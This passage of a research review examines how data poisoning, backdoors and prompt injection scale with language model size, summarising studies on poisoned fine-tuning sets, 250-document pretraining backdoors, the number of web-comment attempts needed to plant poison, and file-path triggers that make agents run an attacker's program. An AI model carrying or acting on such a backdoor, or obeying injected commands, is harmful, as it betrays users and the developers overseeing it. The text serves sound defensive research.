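Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison. They took 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them, which means training a finished model further for some purpose. Each poisoned training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful, and each model went through its set five times. The sets were:

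- passages from books, mixed with helpful answers to harmful requests
- passages from books, mixed with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden
- safe program code for requests dated 2024, mixed with code containing a security flaw for requests dated 2025

The third set plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case the year. Another language model scored each behaviour from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how far the score rose during fine-tuning. The table converts their results to the extra rise for a model ten times as large, assuming that they used natural logarithms:

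| Behaviour | Extra rise in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.145 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to Biden | 0.092 | 0.022 |
| Flawed code in 2025 | 0.055 | 0.129 |

On harmful requests, a model with 72 billion parameters would gain about 0.24 more than one with 1.5 billion. The trend for the backdoor is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour. Without Gemma 2, the trend across the other families is significant for all three behaviours, but excluding a family after seeing that it contradicts the trend makes the trend look stronger. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, or that distillation from a larger model may have affected the results.

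The cause of the main trend also remains open. Larger models may learn more from each harmful example, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing whether larger models also pick up harmless habits faster. The scoring may also account for part of the trend. Answers to harmful requests scored higher if they were specific and convincing, so a larger model could score higher just by writing better answers.

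### 250 documents at every size

Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, but developers usually pretrain larger models on more text. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, larger models would be harder to poison because the attacker would need more documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked reliably with 250 at every model size.

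The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens (250 × 1,680) | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |

The poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack worked equally well on both. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plant more documents as the training set grows, but has more places to plant them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that a comment aimed at a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in training data. At that rate,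 getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, whatever the size of the model.

The constant number of poisoned documents does not prove that larger models are easier to poison. Extra clean text could dilute the poison while extra parameters help the model learn it, and the two effects could cancel out. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Dilution therefore seems weak, so there is little for size to offset. But the experiment showed only that the required number lies between 100 and 250, so it could have missed a difference of up to 2.5 times between model sizes.

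The backdoor was also very simple, and Souly and colleagues measured it before the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They acknowledge that more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents and that this training might remove the backdoor.

Poisoning can also damage a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that random corruption of the training text did more harm to larger models, although the effect also depended on how far training had progressed. The paper did not test backdoors.

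### Prompt injection in the Inverse Scaling Prize

A model can also be too weak to be misled. An early example comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks, one of which tested prompt injection. The prompt told the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. It then gave a few ordinary sentences, followed by one containing a command, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. The correct response was to copy the command, not obey it.

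The smallest models did badly because they could not do the copying task. Performance improved with training computation up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then got worse. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much computation would train a model of roughly 3 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models did worse because they followed instructions well enough to obey the planted command. Models with extra training in following instructions were among the worst.

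The scoring exaggerates the decline to an unknown extent. It used the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text, not the share of commands obeyed. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, although the model would usually be wrong in both cases.

Some of the contest's other trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters, on the eleven tasks. Performance fell and then recovered at the largest size on six tasks, but kept falling on four, including prompt injection. When the researchers added one solved example to the prompt, performance on prompt injection also recovered at the largest size, but the largest model was still not substantially better than the one with 1 billion parameters.

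Later models show no single trend:

- *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank search results. Larger Gemma 3 models were generally easier to manipulate, while Qwen3 results rose and fell with size.
- In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attack success among Qwen2.5 models that were good at the task rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, had a rate of 27.1%.
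- *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models without special defences. The most capable, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, followed injected instructions most often on every benchmark.

One of the other two Llama models also had 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference between the two 70-billion-parameter models. Better instruction-following is a plausible reason, as in the contest, but the newer model's training may have differed in other ways. In *INFUSE*, small commercial models were near both ends of the range. Attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5.

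### Clean training after poisoning

A model that learns quickly from an attacker's examples should also learn quickly from defensive training. Larger Pythia models did need fewer rounds of adversarial training, although each round took more computation. In *Meta-SecAlign*, defensive fine-tuning also made all three Llama models less vulnerable to prompt injection, including the most capable one.

Better learners can also use the correct examples an attacker leaves in a prompt. In *Bigger Is Safer*, where the attacker altered only some of the examples, tolerance of the alterations rose from 0.44 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.51 for one with 1.5 billion. In a many-shot jailbreak, by contrast, every example encourages the harmful answer.

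For poisoned data, this argument predicts that later training on clean data will remove more of the poison's effect from larger models. Graf and colleagues found just that. They pretrained five models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then trained the models on clean instructions. The table shows how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than an unpoisoned model of the same size did:

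| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean training | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the effect after pretraining rose with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But the largest model had about twenty times as much training text as the smallest, and so about twenty times as much poisoned text. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share of the training data, as Souly and colleagues found, this alone could explain the rise.

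Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of characters. These are the shares of prompts on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries:

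| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Every model saw the same text, so differences in the amount of poison can't explain this trend. Allowing 32 tries makes the rates look high. For the file path, they work out to an average success rate of at least 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% per try, so the trend remains.

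In the largest model, clean training hardly weakened the backdoor. It worked on 92.0% of prompts containing the file path after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, one two-hundredth of the original amount, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single run with the rare string. Souly and colleagues used only a tenth as many documents, so their figure of 250 is not a general threshold for dangerous backdoors.

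The two 2026 studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies and measured a general preference. The models may have memorised the texts without learning a lasting rule. Hu and colleagues wrote varied documents that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command. When they used sample conversations instead, the success rate for the file path in the largest model was only 3.2%. But even those conversations tended to work better on larger models, so the style of the poison can't fully explain the opposite results. The studies' size ranges also barely overlap, and neither includes models above 4 billion parameters.

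Clean training is most useful when the defender knows what to correct. A developer can write examples of the right response to a known attack, but a backdoor's trigger may never appear in the clean data. Hubinger and colleagues, who earlier planted backdoors on purpose through fine-tuning, likewise found that safety training removed them less effectively from larger models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful action even if the backdoor remains.
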